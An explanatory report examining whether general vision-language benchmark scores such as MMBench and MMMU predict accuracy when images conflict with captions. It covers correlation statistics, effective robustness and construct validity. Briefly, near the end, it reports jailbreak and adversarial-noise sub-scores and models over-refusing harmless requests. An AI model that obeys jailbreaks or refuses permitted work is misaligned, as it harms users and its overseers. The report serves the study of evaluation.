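# Whether general multimodal benchmark scores predict performance when image and text conflict

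## General benchmarks, conflict tests and the question between them

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Developers and buyers compare these models mainly by their accuracy on general benchmarks, such as MMBench and MMMU, which test a broad range of multimodal skills. The average across these benchmarks serves as a headline capability score. On general benchmarks, the image and text normally agree. In conflict tests, the image disagrees with accompanying text, with text inside the image, or with what the model has learned to expect. A model that ranks high on a general benchmark may or may not rank high on a conflict test, which matters to anyone whose images and documents do not always match.

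One MMBench item consists of a picture, the question "How many apples are there in the image?" and the options 4, 3, 2 and 1. The right answer is 4. Adding a caption that reads "A photo of three apples" turns it into a conflict item. The right answer is still 4, because the question is about the image, but the caption now supports the wrong answer 3. Clean accuracy is accuracy on the original items, and conflict accuracy is accuracy on the items with conflicting captions, scored by what the image shows.

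### How MMBench and MMMU arrive at a score

The apple question comes from *MMBench* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2023). The revised version of April 2024 has 3,217 multiple-choice questions, each with two to four options. Student volunteers collected the questions, more than 80% of them from the Internet. Each question tests one of 20 abilities, such as object localization or social reasoning, and each ability has at least 125 questions so that no single ability dominates the total.

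The scoring rule, CircularEval, is stricter than ordinary multiple-choice scoring. Evaluators put a four-option question to the model four times, moving the options along by one place each time, and give credit only if the model is right every time. The headline score is the share of questions the model answers correctly in every pass. In the worked example with the apples, the model finds the 4 in three passes and misses it in the other, so it gets no credit. Someone guessing at random would get a four-option question right 25% of the time in a single pass but only about 0.4% of the time in all four. The rule can sharply lower weak models' scores. When Liu and colleagues switched to it, OpenFlamingo v2 fell from 36.7% to 2.6% on the public part of the test, while GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading vision model, lost about 11 points.

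*MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) tests expert knowledge with about 11,500 questions from college exams, quizzes and textbooks in 30 subjects, from art to engineering. The images include charts, maps, sheet music and chemical structures. About 94% of the questions are multiple-choice, usually with four options, and the rest require a short open answer. Most published scores come from either the 900 validation questions or the 10,500 test questions. The headline score is a micro-average, which counts every question equally, so subjects with more questions weigh more.

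GPT-4V's 55.7% average on the test questions combines 76.3% in the humanities and social sciences with 41.7% in technology and engineering, which supplied almost three times as many questions. Two models could have the same average with quite different strengths. Ninety college seniors, who could use their textbooks but not the Internet, answered the validation questions in their own subjects. The weakest group scored 76.2% and the strongest 88.6%.

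MMMU includes some cases where image and text conflict. Yue and colleagues analysed 150 of GPT-4V's errors, attributed 35% to perception, and noted that the model often favoured text over the image. In one case, it relied on its textual understanding of "imperialism" even though the cartoon portrayed the United States as a saviour. But MMMU doesn't score such cases separately, so a model that stopped making this mistake would gain a few points at most, and readers couldn't tell from the total score why it had improved.

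Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built *MMMU-Pro* as a harder successor to MMMU. They first removed questions that text-only language models could answer, then raised the number of options to as many as ten, which left 1,730 questions. They also made a second copy of each question as a screenshot or photo, so the model has to read the question from the image. The official score is the average of a model's scores on the ten-option and screenshot versions. Every model they tested scored 16.8 to 26.9 points lower than on MMMU.

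The screenshots also changed the order of some models, although they add no conflict. VILA-1.5-40B scored higher than MiniCPM-V2.6 on MMMU (51.9% to 49.8%) but lower on the screenshots (14.1% to 24.2%). Since presenting the same questions in a new way can reverse the order of two models, adding a false caption might do so too.

### Where the leading models stand in late 2026

On Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark*, a leaderboard from an independent testing firm, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon lead with 89% each, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 88%. On Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* leaderboard, dated 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 90.64%, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 89.88% and Claude Fable 5 with 89.31%. The two sets of scores are not directly comparable because Vals AI used the four-option version of the benchmark, which is easier. In the original MMMU-Pro experiments, GPT-4o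 scored 64.7% with four options and 54.0% with ten.

Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because performance has saturated. The first 16 models in its table are within 3.3 points of each other, and the firm puts the standard deviation of a score at about one point, so the order of neighbouring models in that group means very little. Lower in the table, Qwen 3.5 Plus scored 22.77%, roughly what guessing would yield, while the cheaper Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 81.91%. That gap looks more like a failed run or a fault in how the answers were read than a difference in visual ability, which is a reason for caution about leaderboards in general.

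Scores for the current leaders on the two older tests are hard to find. AI Stats, a tracker that infers some missing scores from related models, lists 80.72% on the original MMMU for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and 81.4% for the smaller Qwen 3.5 35B A3B, from February 2026. In Wizwand's *Multimodal Question Answering on MMBench*, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL tops a May 2026 list of small models at 83.6. GPT-4V scored 74.3% in the MMBench paper. The settings may differ, so the comparison is loose, but if a model that small does this well, the test probably has little room left to separate the largest models.

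Developers have started to report other benchmarks. The model card that Qwen published in August 2026 for Qwen3.8-27B lists many vision results, covering computer use, visual mathematics, charts and documents, but none for MMMU, MMMU-Pro or MMBench. Top scores on newer tests still leave room for improvement. Gemini 4 Carbon leads Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a set of 161 tasks on scientific images, with 64%. In Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026), agents produce reports and spreadsheets from architectural drawings, engineering schematics and clinical scans, and Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 57%. Neither test is designed to make image and text conflict, so whether its scores predict performance when they do is an open question, as it is for the older benchmarks.

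### Three types of conflict

The false caption on the apple picture is an example of false text beside the image. The model receives this text as typed input, in the same channel as the question. It may be a caption, a retrieved passage or a remark by the user. Testers can add such text to almost any existing item, so they can easily compare the same model on the same picture with and without the conflict.

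Text can also be false inside the image. Suppose someone photographs the four apples beside a paper note that reads "3 apples", and the typed prompt contains nothing false. Scoring "by what the image shows" needs a little care here, because the image also shows the 3 on the note. The answer 3 is wrong for "How many apples are there?" but right for "What number is written on the note?"

When an image contradicts common knowledge, the conflict doesn't require false text. The usual example is a counterfactual image, such as a dog with five legs, with a question asking how many legs the dog has. The model's language prior, the answer it would favour from its text training alone, pulls it away from the picture. Failures are harder to interpret here than in the other two cases. A model that answers "four" may have missed the extra leg, or its visual component may have registered five legs but the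 prior overrode it. With a false caption, the plain version of the item at least shows whether the model could count the apples to begin with.

### Why a hallucination test is not always a conflict test

Hallucination tests measure whether a model asserts things the image does not show. Researchers often use them in place of conflict tests. The two best-known, POPE and HallusionBench, differ considerably in how suitable they are for this.

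*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) introduced POPE (polling-based object probing evaluation), which consists of yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?". The main version uses 500 photographs with six questions each, half about objects that are present and half about objects that are not. The absent objects are chosen at random, from the most common objects in the image collection, or from those that most often appear with the objects in the photograph. For a picture of a dining table, the last method might yield a chair or a fork. InstructBLIP, the best of the five models in the original comparison, had 88.73% accuracy when the absent objects were random, 81.37% when they were common, and 74.37% when they were ones that often appear with the objects shown.

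POPE's questions contain no false statements, and its photographs are ordinary. A model that wrongly reports a chair has hallucinated, but no caption told it that there was a chair, and a table without chairs doesn't contradict common knowledge. Questions about companion objects come close to a conflict because the model has learned to expect those objects, but the conflict is mild. A high POPE score is therefore no direct evidence of how the model would treat a confident false caption.

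F1 scores in the high sixties on POPE also give almost no information about what a model sees. F1, the usual POPE metric, combines the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of the objects present that it finds. A model that answers "yes" to every question is right half the time but still gets an F1 of about 67, and MultiModal-GPT did almost exactly this.

HallusionBench (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is closer to a conflict test, at least in part. It has 1,129 yes/no questions and 346 images, of which 165 are originals and 181 are copies edited by hand. The edits include flipping the picture, masking parts of it, altering characters, and changing colours or objects. Originals and edited copies are paired so that the same question can have different answers for each.

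One test question asks whether New Mexico is larger than Texas, which a model may well know without a map. The question is paired with an accurate map and with one where the two states' names are swapped, so that the second map conflicts with what the model remembers. A model that answered from memory both times would get half credit under accuracy over all questions. It would get none under question-pair accuracy, which requires a correct answer for every image in the set. In the original experiments, GPT-4V reached 31.42% on question-pair accuracy, and the other models stayed below 16%.

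Even so, only some HallusionBench questions test conflict. The benchmark has 178 questions with no image, where "uncertain" is an acceptable answer, 447 with unedited images and 504 with edited ones. In 314 of those 504, the question has no answer apart from the picture, so there may be no prior knowledge for the edit to contradict, although some alter famous optical illusions for which a model may well have memorised the usual answer. The other 190 are the clearest conflicts, since they use charts, tables, maps and printed text where the model could have an answer in memory. So conflict items make up between a sixth and a bit under half of the test, depending on how one counts, and the overall accuracy combines them with all the other questions.

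Papers differ in how they classify these tests and which questions they use. *PEAR* (2026), a paper on training vision-language models, lists POPE under general benchmarks next to MMMU. *Dynamic Alignment Compensation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) puts POPE and HallusionBench in a hallucination suite and MMBench in a general one. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) uses only the 951 HallusionBench questions that have an image. These differences matter when predicting one score from another. For example, an average that includes POPE will predict POPE scores somewhat better than it should.

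### The question

One can test whether general benchmark scores predict performance under conflict by comparing every pair of vision-language models in a group and counting how often the model with the higher general score also scores higher when image and text conflict. A result of 50% would mean the general score predicts no better than a coin toss, and 100% would mean both tests rank the models in the same order. Researchers more often report a rank correlation, which measures how closely the two rankings agree.

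*The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, 2025), a survey of multimodal testing, argues that high performance on saturated benchmarks often masks basic weaknesses. That is plausible, but models could still rank the same on conflict tests as on general benchmarks, because every model might have the same weakness to the same degree.

The POPE paper contains a small, early example of two models reversing rank. On one set of images, MiniGPT-4 scored higher than LLaVA on POPE (72.47 to 66.64) but lower on ordinary visual questions (38.69 to 50.51). This comparison covers only one pair of old models on a hallucination test, and LLaVA's POPE score is what a model would get by always answering "yes". How useful a general score is also depends on which models are compared. It may well separate Claude Fable 5.1 from Llama 3.2 Vision (11B), which are more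 than 50 points apart in Vals AI's table, yet be useless for choosing among the top 16, which is the choice most buyers face.

Whether general benchmark scores predict performance on conflicting inputs matters most clearly in document checking. An insurer might have a model compare a claim form with a photograph of a car's odometer. If the form gives 42,000 kilometres and the photograph shows 47,000, the model's task is to find the disagreement, but a model that favours the typed figure will report a match. MMMU-Pro has no items like this, so an insurer who picks the model with the best MMMU-Pro score is assuming that the ranking also holds for document checking.

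Builders of retrieval systems take a similar risk, since their software places retrieved passages beside the user's picture, and some of those passages will be out of date or about a different product. But these builders sometimes want the model to follow the text. For example, yesterday's price list should outweigh a photograph of last year's shelf label. Conflict accuracy counts only answers that follow the image as correct, so even a perfect prediction of it would not fully settle which model to choose.

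## What it means for one score to predict another

Counting correctly ordered pairs of models gives a result that is easy to picture, but most papers report a correlation coefficient. Pearson's correlation, r, measures how closely the points of a scatter plot follow a straight line. Picture one point for each vision-language model, with its general benchmark score on the horizontal axis and its conflict accuracy on the vertical axis. If every point lies on a rising line, r is 1. If every point lies on a falling line, r is −1, and without any linear trend it is 0. The formula is

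r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

where x and y are a model's two scores and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all models. A model that is above average on both tests, or below average on both, pushes r up. A model that is above average on only one of them pushes r down.

Spearman's rank correlation applies the same formula to the models' ranks instead of their scores. For n models without ties, it simplifies to 1 − 6D / [n(n² − 1)], where D is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. Ranks ignore the size of the gaps between scores, so one extreme score distorts the correlation less. The correlation is also 1 whenever the models with higher scores on one benchmark always have higher scores on the other, even if the relation is curved.

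### Turning a coefficient into pairs of models

Kendall's τ (tau), a third coefficient, is the share of pairs that both tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The share of wrongly ordered pairs is therefore (1 − τ)/2, as *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) points out. For normally distributed scores, τ equals (2/π) · arcsin(r), a result found in *The Bivariate Normal Copula* (2009). Together these give the chance that two tests order a random pair of models the same way:

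1/2 + arcsin(r)/π (with the arcsine in radians)

| Correlation r | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.6 | 70% |
| 0.8 | 80% |
| 0.9 | 86% |
| 0.96 | 91% |

At a correlation of 0.6, the model with the higher general score has the lower conflict score in three pairs out of ten. The table is also approximately right for rank correlations, since a Pearson correlation of 0.6 between normally distributed scores corresponds to a Spearman correlation of 0.58. The percentages are averages over all pairs, including easy ones such as a leading model against a very weak one. When two models have nearly the same general score, the chance that the higher-scoring one also has the higher conflict score is closer to 50%.

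A coin toss is also an easy standard to beat. *RehearsalBench* (2026) tests whether AI models can predict the effects of changes in a company, and compares its ranking of the models with their ranking on real changes. Ranking the models by price per output token ordered 67% of pairs correctly, and a popular leaderboard based on users' votes ordered 60% correctly. If a general benchmark orders two-thirds of pairs correctly on a conflict test, a buyer may therefore learn little more from it than from the models' prices.

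### Conflict accuracy, retention and text preference

Papers on conflict report at least three outcomes, and a general score may predict one of them well and another not at all. Three are conflict accuracy, retention (conflict accuracy divided by clean accuracy), and the text preference ratio, which is the share of answers that follow the text among those that follow either the image or the text.

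The five models below are invented. Each answers 100 clean items and the same 100 items with a false caption.

| Invented model | Clean accuracy | Conflict accuracy | Retention | Answers that follow the caption | Text preference ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 72% | 80% | 24 | 25% |
| B | 80% | 56% | 70% | 24 | 30% |
| C | 70% | 53% | 76% | 27 | 34% |
| D | 60% | 51% | 85% | 9 | 15% |
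| E | 50% | 37% | 74% | 13 | 26% |

The models rank in the same order, A, B, C, D, E, on clean accuracy and conflict accuracy, so the rank correlation is 1 and clean accuracy predicts the conflict ranking perfectly. On retention, models A to E rank 2, 5, 3, 1 and 4. The squared differences between these ranks and the clean accuracy ranks add up to 20, so the rank correlation between clean accuracy and retention is 1 − 120/120 = 0. Clean accuracy therefore does not predict which of these models best withstands a false caption.

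Both results can hold because of simple arithmetic. By the definition of retention,

conflict accuracy = clean accuracy × retention

so clean accuracy is a factor of the very score it is supposed to predict. Suppose that clean accuracy and retention are unrelated and vary by about the same percentage from model to model. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between clean and conflict accuracy is then 1/√2, or about 0.71, which means 75% of pairs in the right order. If clean accuracy varies twice as much as retention, the correlation rises to 0.89. A paper that reports a correlation of 0.7 between clean and conflict accuracy hasn't yet shown that better models resist conflict better. The same applies, less strongly, to a general benchmark score, since it usually correlates with clean accuracy on the conflict test's own items.

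The correlation is still useful for choosing a model. Model A is the better choice for someone who only wants the most right answers on conflicting documents, whatever the reason for its lead. But the arithmetic matters when a developer claims that a high general score is evidence of resistance to false text.

Retention has weaknesses too. A model that ignores its input and guesses on yes/no questions scores about 50% with or without a caption, so its retention is 100%. Chance can also make retention and clean accuracy look negatively related when they aren't, because a model that gets lucky on the clean items has higher clean accuracy and lower retention. Researchers can avoid this by using one half of the clean items to rank the models and the other half to calculate retention.

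The text preference ratio leaves out answers that follow neither source. Models A and E have nearly the same ratio, 25% and 26%, although A gets almost twice as many conflict items right, because the ratio excludes 50 mistakes by E that have nothing to do with the caption. A high ratio isn't always a fault. If the model can't make out the apples in a blurred photograph, trusting the caption is a sensible guess. Experiments with false text inside the image show that the rates of the three outcomes (following the image, the text or neither) vary separately in real models too.

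### Why a correlation may be too high or too low

Many papers on conflict compare only ten or so models, which is too few to estimate a correlation precisely. The usual 95% interval, as *Underestimation of Pearson's product moment correlation statistic* notes, uses the method Fisher published in 1925. It transforms r with the inverse hyperbolic tangent, adds and subtracts 1.96/√(n − 3), and transforms the results back. For r = 0.7 and 10 models, the interval runs from 0.13 to 0.92, which corresponds to the two scores ranking between 54% and 87% of model pairs in the same order. With 50 models, the interval would run from 0.52 to 0.82. Rank correlations need a slightly larger margin. With the adjustment described in *An introduction to new robust linear and monotonic correlation coefficients*, a rank correlation of 0.7 over 10 models has an interval of about 0.04 to 0.93.

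The choice of test items adds more uncertainty. In *RehearsalBench*, the rank correlation between the benchmark and real changes was 0.92 across 12 models. Leaving out two of the real changes, both at US banks, lowered it to 0.73.

A narrow range of models has a more predictable effect. Correlations depend on how much the models differ, and if they are all about equally good, even a useful test looks poor. The standard formula is

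r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where u is the spread of scores in the narrow group divided by the spread in the full group. If r is 0.8 and the spread shrinks to 40%, r′ is 0.32/0.68, or about 0.47. The share of correctly ordered pairs drops from 80% to 66%, although the relation between the two tests is the same as before.

Admissions researchers face this problem because they have later grades only for the applicants who got in. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* recalls that the psychologist Cyril Burt warned of the "time-honoured fallacy" of judging an entrance exam by how well it predicts the ranking of the students it selected. Researchers can correct for the narrower range, but *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* cautions that they need to know the right reference population and how much its members vary. For vision-language models, the right population depends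 on the purpose. Someone asking whether MMMU measures anything relevant to image-text conflict needs the correlation over a wide range of models. A buyer choosing among the top 16 needs the low, uncorrected correlation for those models. Across leaderboards, correlations do tend to be weaker among strong models.

Noise in the tests also lowers correlations. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between models rather than chance. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the true correlation is 0.8 and the reliabilities are 0.9 and 0.7, the observed correlation would be 0.8 × √(0.9 × 0.7), or about 0.63. A conflict test with only a few hundred items could easily have a reliability of 0.7, at least among similar models, so a modest correlation doesn't prove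 that the test measures a separate ability.

Noise weakens a correlation more when the models' true scores are close together. If the true scores shrink to 40% of their former spread while the noise stays the same, a reliability of 0.9 falls to 0.59. The top of Vals AI's MMMU-Pro table is an extreme case. If the top 16 scores were spaced evenly, their standard deviation would be about one point, no more than the noise in a single score. No conflict test could correlate much with the order of those 16 models, however good the test was.

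All of these calculations treat models as independent observations, which they are not. Two sizes of the same Qwen release share most of their training data and methods, so the second adds less information than a model from another developer would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they come from the same developer or share a base architecture. If ten related models carry only as much information as five unrelated ones, the interval around r = 0.7 widens to between −0.48 and 0.98. Few papers on conflict account for this, but Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) did in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, a study of 53 models from 31 families. They repeatedly sampled whole families with replacement and recalculated the correlation each time to see how much it varied.

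The choice of models can even reverse the sign of a correlation. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) found that scores on MATH, a mathematics test, and MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, had a correlation of about 0.50 across 4,576 language models but −0.64 within a selected group of 188. The paper attributes the reversal to model size. Larger models tend to do better on both tests, which creates a positive correlation across the whole collection even if the two skills trade off among the selected models. Release date can have a similar effect. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 12 benchmarks on a leaderboard of frontier models and found that release date explained about half of the variation in their main common factor. A general score could therefore predict accuracy on image-text conflicts across five years of models mostly because newer models do better on both, and still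 be a poor guide to which of two models released in the same month handles conflicts better.

### Effective robustness

Researchers in image classification faced almost the same question before vision-language models became common. They wanted to know whether a classifier's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, predicted its accuracy under a distribution shift, meaning on pictures that differ systematically from the training data. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of two models. Under the shift, one drops from 80% to 75% and the other from 90% to 76%. The second is still more accurate on the shifted pictures, but it lost 14 percentage points and the first lost only 5, so comparing only their accuracy after the shift confuses general accuracy with robustness.

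Their solution was to ask how accurate a model should be under the shift, given its clean accuracy. They fitted a line to 78 ordinary ImageNet models and defined effective robustness as

effective robustness = accuracy under shift − accuracy predicted from clean accuracy

A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero, and one above it does better than its clean accuracy predicts. For ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected in much the same way as the original, clean accuracy explained nearly all the variation between ordinary models. On three other new datasets, it explained 83% to 95%.

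The same method works for the five invented models. The best-fit line through their scores is conflict accuracy = 1.3 + 0.75 × clean accuracy. It predicts 46.3% for model D, which actually scores 51%, so D's effective robustness is +4.7 points. It predicts 61.3% for model B, which scores 56%, so B's effective robustness is −5.3 points. D is the best of the five and B the worst on this measure, as they are on retention. The two measures can disagree because retention compares a model with its own clean score, while effective robustness compares it with other models. For example, if every model lost half its accuracy, they could all fall exactly on the line. Each would then have an effective robustness of zero and the ranking would be perfectly predictable, but none of the models would be safe to use on conflicting documents.

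A model above the line can still be a bad choice. Taori and colleagues found this with classifiers trained to withstand tiny, deliberately misleading changes to pictures. On a test of small changes between video frames, these classifiers' effective robustness averaged 6.7 points. But among the models built on ResNet-50, a common design, accuracy on the hard frames was on average 8.5 points lower than without the training. The training had lowered general accuracy so much that the extra robustness didn't make up for it. Training against false captions could have the same drawback, so a fair report needs to give the change in conflict accuracy as well as the distance from the line.

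*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern networks, on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled pictures. After both accuracies were rescaled to spread out values near 0% and 100%, clean accuracy explained over 99% of the variation in accuracy on several shifted versions of the set. Making a model larger or training it for longer changed both accuracies but kept the model on the same line relating them. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports the same for the amount of training data, provided the kind of data stays the same. If conflict between image and text worked like these shifts, general benchmarks would predict performance under conflict very well, and scaling up would raise both scores without making models more resistant to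 conflict than their general scores predict.

Ordinary benchmark scores may not predict scores on items where image and text conflict. Miller and colleagues found no linear relationship between accuracy on tissue images from hospitals in the training data and accuracy on images from a new hospital. Models that scored 95% on the first scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the second. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can make the correlation between two such scores negative. This can also happen with shortcuts, features that usually go along with the right answer but are not the reason for it. A caption is plausibly a shortcut. Since captions in training data mostly match their pictures, a model that relies on them may do better on ordinary items and worse when the caption is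 false. This is only an analogy, because these experiments used image classifiers or simple mathematical models, but a positive correlation can't be taken for granted.

The line also depends on which models and which clean test set are used to fit it. For wildlife photographs from camera traps, Miller and colleagues needed one line for models first trained on ImageNet and another for models trained from scratch. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) points out that the original measure of effective robustness relies on a single clean test set, which is a problem when models were trained on different data. Vision-language models nearly always were, and their developers often don't disclose what the training data contained.

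The way researchers select test items also affects how two scores relate. ImageNet-A contains only pictures that one ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance on this set, while accuracy rose steeply among stronger models. A conflict test built from items that fooled one model could show a similar pattern, which a single correlation would hide.

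### Construct validity

A high correlation between two tests doesn't show what either one measures. Construct validity is the degree to which a test score measures the ability it is meant to measure. According to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language model benchmarks, a high score on a test with low construct validity may be irrelevant or even misleading. Zhu cites its finding that only 53.4% of the benchmarks came with any evidence of construct validity.

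Philosophers disagree about what such evidence has to show. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three views. The first requires that the ability exist inside the model and cause the scores. The second requires support for the conclusion people draw from a score. On the third, which Freiesleben prefers, an ability gets its meaning from its expected relations to other abilities and tests. The third view suits this question because it treats validity as a set of predictions about correlations.

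A test should agree with other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) illustrates this with two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. A model that does well on one should do well on the other. But if MATH correlated just as highly with a geography quiz, there would be no reason to think it measured mathematics rather than general test performance.

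The second check is awkward for conflict tests because a buyer wants general benchmarks to predict conflict accuracy as well as possible, but the better they do so, the weaker the case that a conflict test measures anything new. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that many AI safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability, so developers could present ordinary progress in capability as progress in safety. For comparison, the paper reports a correlation of 0.815 between the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission exams with much the same purpose. Capability benchmarks for language models correlated at 0.675 on average, and Ren and colleagues call anything below 0.40 low. By the formula for pairs, these three correlations correspond to about 80%, 74% and 63%.

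Desai and colleagues applied both checks to 56 benchmarks. Tests of reasoning correlated about as strongly with tests of knowledge as with each other, so the two labels hardly distinguished different abilities. Some benchmarks seemed to have the wrong label. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions such as which of two people is strong, when the only information given is that they go to the gym together. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model may get this wrong because of prejudice or poor reasoning. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more with reasoning tests than with other tests of bias. A conflict test could be mislabeled in the same way, since it may mostly measure reading if its false captions are long and complicated.

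In the same study, sharing a score format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by another model, predicted the correlation between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a concept. A conflict test may therefore agree with MMBench partly because both are multiple-choice, or disagree with it partly because the conflict test uses free answers.

Desai and colleagues also found two concepts that were clearly distinct. Models better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones that sounded harmful. Tests of conflict may need a similar counterpart, because a model that ignored every caption would have excellent conflict accuracy. Only items where the text is right and the image is out of date would reveal the problem.

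One overall score may not be enough for prediction, even when a benchmark fails the discriminant check. Zhu tested four benchmarks of paid professional work and multi-step tool use, and their scores were so closely tied to the other benchmarks that they formed no separate factor. With the statistical methods that fitted best, three factors still predicted a held-out benchmark slightly better than one general factor did. With a different type of method, the general factor predicted better. This suggests that a model's separate results for, say, reading text in images and counting objects could predict its performance on image-text conflicts better than its overall average does, even if conflict tests turn out not to measure a separate ability.

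## Correlations across leaderboards

Researchers can test whether general scores predict conflict scores by running many models on both kinds of test and correlating the results. The closest studies usually compare a general benchmark with a hallucination test, or with a broad measure of trustworthiness that includes only a few conflict items, rather than with a pure conflict test. Their correlation coefficients are therefore hard to interpret without knowing what each test includes.

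### Early results

In *ChEF*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested nine models, including LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, on MMBench and six other measures. One of these was hallucination, which they tested with POPE-style yes/no questions. They described the Pearson correlation between the hallucination score and MMBench accuracy as strong. InstructBLIP and Shikra, the two best models on MMBench, also hallucinated least.

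With only nine models, a correlation coefficient of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.29 to 0.96. The correlation may also have little to do with the models' visual ability. Shi and colleagues found that LLaVA and LAMM tended to choose option D over C, and Shikra tended to choose A over D. Models were less accurate on the letters they chose more often. The paper attributes these tendencies to hallucination, but a tendency to pick a certain letter, or to answer "yes", could lower both scores without any shared visual weakness.

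The scores in the same paper support this doubt. MME, another general benchmark, consists of yes/no questions, so like MMBench it gives the possible answers in the question. The researchers ran a third general benchmark, SEED-Bench, without showing the options. Over the nine models, MMBench has a rank correlation of 0.80 with MME but only 0.33 with SEED-Bench (both calculated here from the published scores). LLaMA-Adapter v2 came third on MMBench and last on SEED-Bench. With so few models, either coefficient could be far from the true value, but if two general benchmarks can rank models this differently when the format changes, a strong correlation between two tests with similar formats is weak evidence of a common ability.

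In *MultiTrust*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested the trustworthiness of 21 models, 17 of them open-source. They reported that open-source models were catching up with or even overtaking proprietary ones on general benchmarks, but remained well behind on trustworthiness. In *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) extended the benchmark to 30 models under the name MultiTrust-X. They found a Pearson correlation of 0.69 between general capability, measured by MME and MMBench, and the overall trustworthiness score, which corresponds to both measures ranking about 74% of model pairs in the same order. The 95% interval for the correlation is 0.44 to 0.84, even if one treats the 30 models as independent.

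### What the trustworthiness score contains

The overall score in MultiTrust-X is the average of ten sub-scores, two each for truthfulness, robustness, safety, fairness and privacy. Only one of the ten, which the paper calls "misguided mistakes", is mainly about misleading inputs. It combines three tasks:

- questions about an image that contain a factual error
- questions about optical illusions and other confusing pictures
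- factual questions that need no picture, shown with a faulty one

The first task is close to giving the model a false caption. In the third, the factual answer is correct, so a model does best by ignoring the image, whereas conflict accuracy is higher when a model follows the image. A model that always believed the text would tend to fail the first task and pass the third. If the three tasks count equally, false text beside an image makes up about a thirtieth of the overall score.

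Safety, fairness and privacy make up six of the ten sub-scores, and in most of those tasks the model should refuse to answer. The GPT-4 and Claude families scored highest, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to their developers' alignment work and safety mechanisms. The best existing open-source model was Phi-3.5-Vision, which had extensive safety training before its release. Because the ranking depends so much on refusals, it would be of very little use to an insurer comparing claim forms with odometer photographs.

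### Misleading inputs, attacks and jailbreaks

The table below gives rank correlations between scores on ordinary questions (the "inherent deficiency" sub-score, which covers recognition and reasoning) and five other sub-scores. It covers the 16 models with the lowest overall scores, all open-source, from InternLM-XComposer2 down to mPLUG-Owl. The correlations were calculated for this report from the sub-scores in the paper's main table and do not appear in the paper.

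| Sub-score | Example of a task | Rank correlation with ordinary questions | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading inputs | Answering a question with a false premise | 0.74 | 0.32 to 0.92 |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Describing pictures in unusual artistic styles | 0.57 | 0.07 to 0.85 |
| Adversarial attacks | Describing a picture with noise designed to mislead | 0.51 | −0.01 to 0.82 |
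| Jailbreaking | Refusing a harmful request written inside an image | 0.11 | −0.41 to 0.58 |
| Privacy leakage | Keeping a password from earlier in the conversation secret | 0.06 | −0.45 to 0.54 |

The intervals are wide and overlap, so the order of the rows is only suggestive. The 0.74 in the top row is close to the 0.71 that arithmetic alone can produce, so models with higher general scores may be no harder to mislead despite that correlation.

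There are also clear exceptions among the stronger models. Qwen2-VL scored higher than Gemini 1.0 Pro on ordinary questions (68.74 to 65.11) but 17 points lower on misleading inputs (50.00 to 67.34). Zhang and colleagues note that open-source models were generally more susceptible to misleading visual content than proprietary ones. Knowing whether a model is open-source or proprietary may therefore help predict its resistance to misleading inputs, even when its general score is known.

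The adversarial results depend partly on the attack. The researchers added noise designed to mislead models in general, not tailored to each one. The noise cut some models' accuracy at describing pictures from above 90% to below 20%. Two advanced open-source models were the easiest to attack, while CogVLM and InternVL-Chat held up much better. The paper suggests that the noise transferred less well to these two because they use larger, specialised visual encoders, the components that turn pictures into numbers. If so, part of the ranking reflects how a model was built rather than how well it understands pictures.

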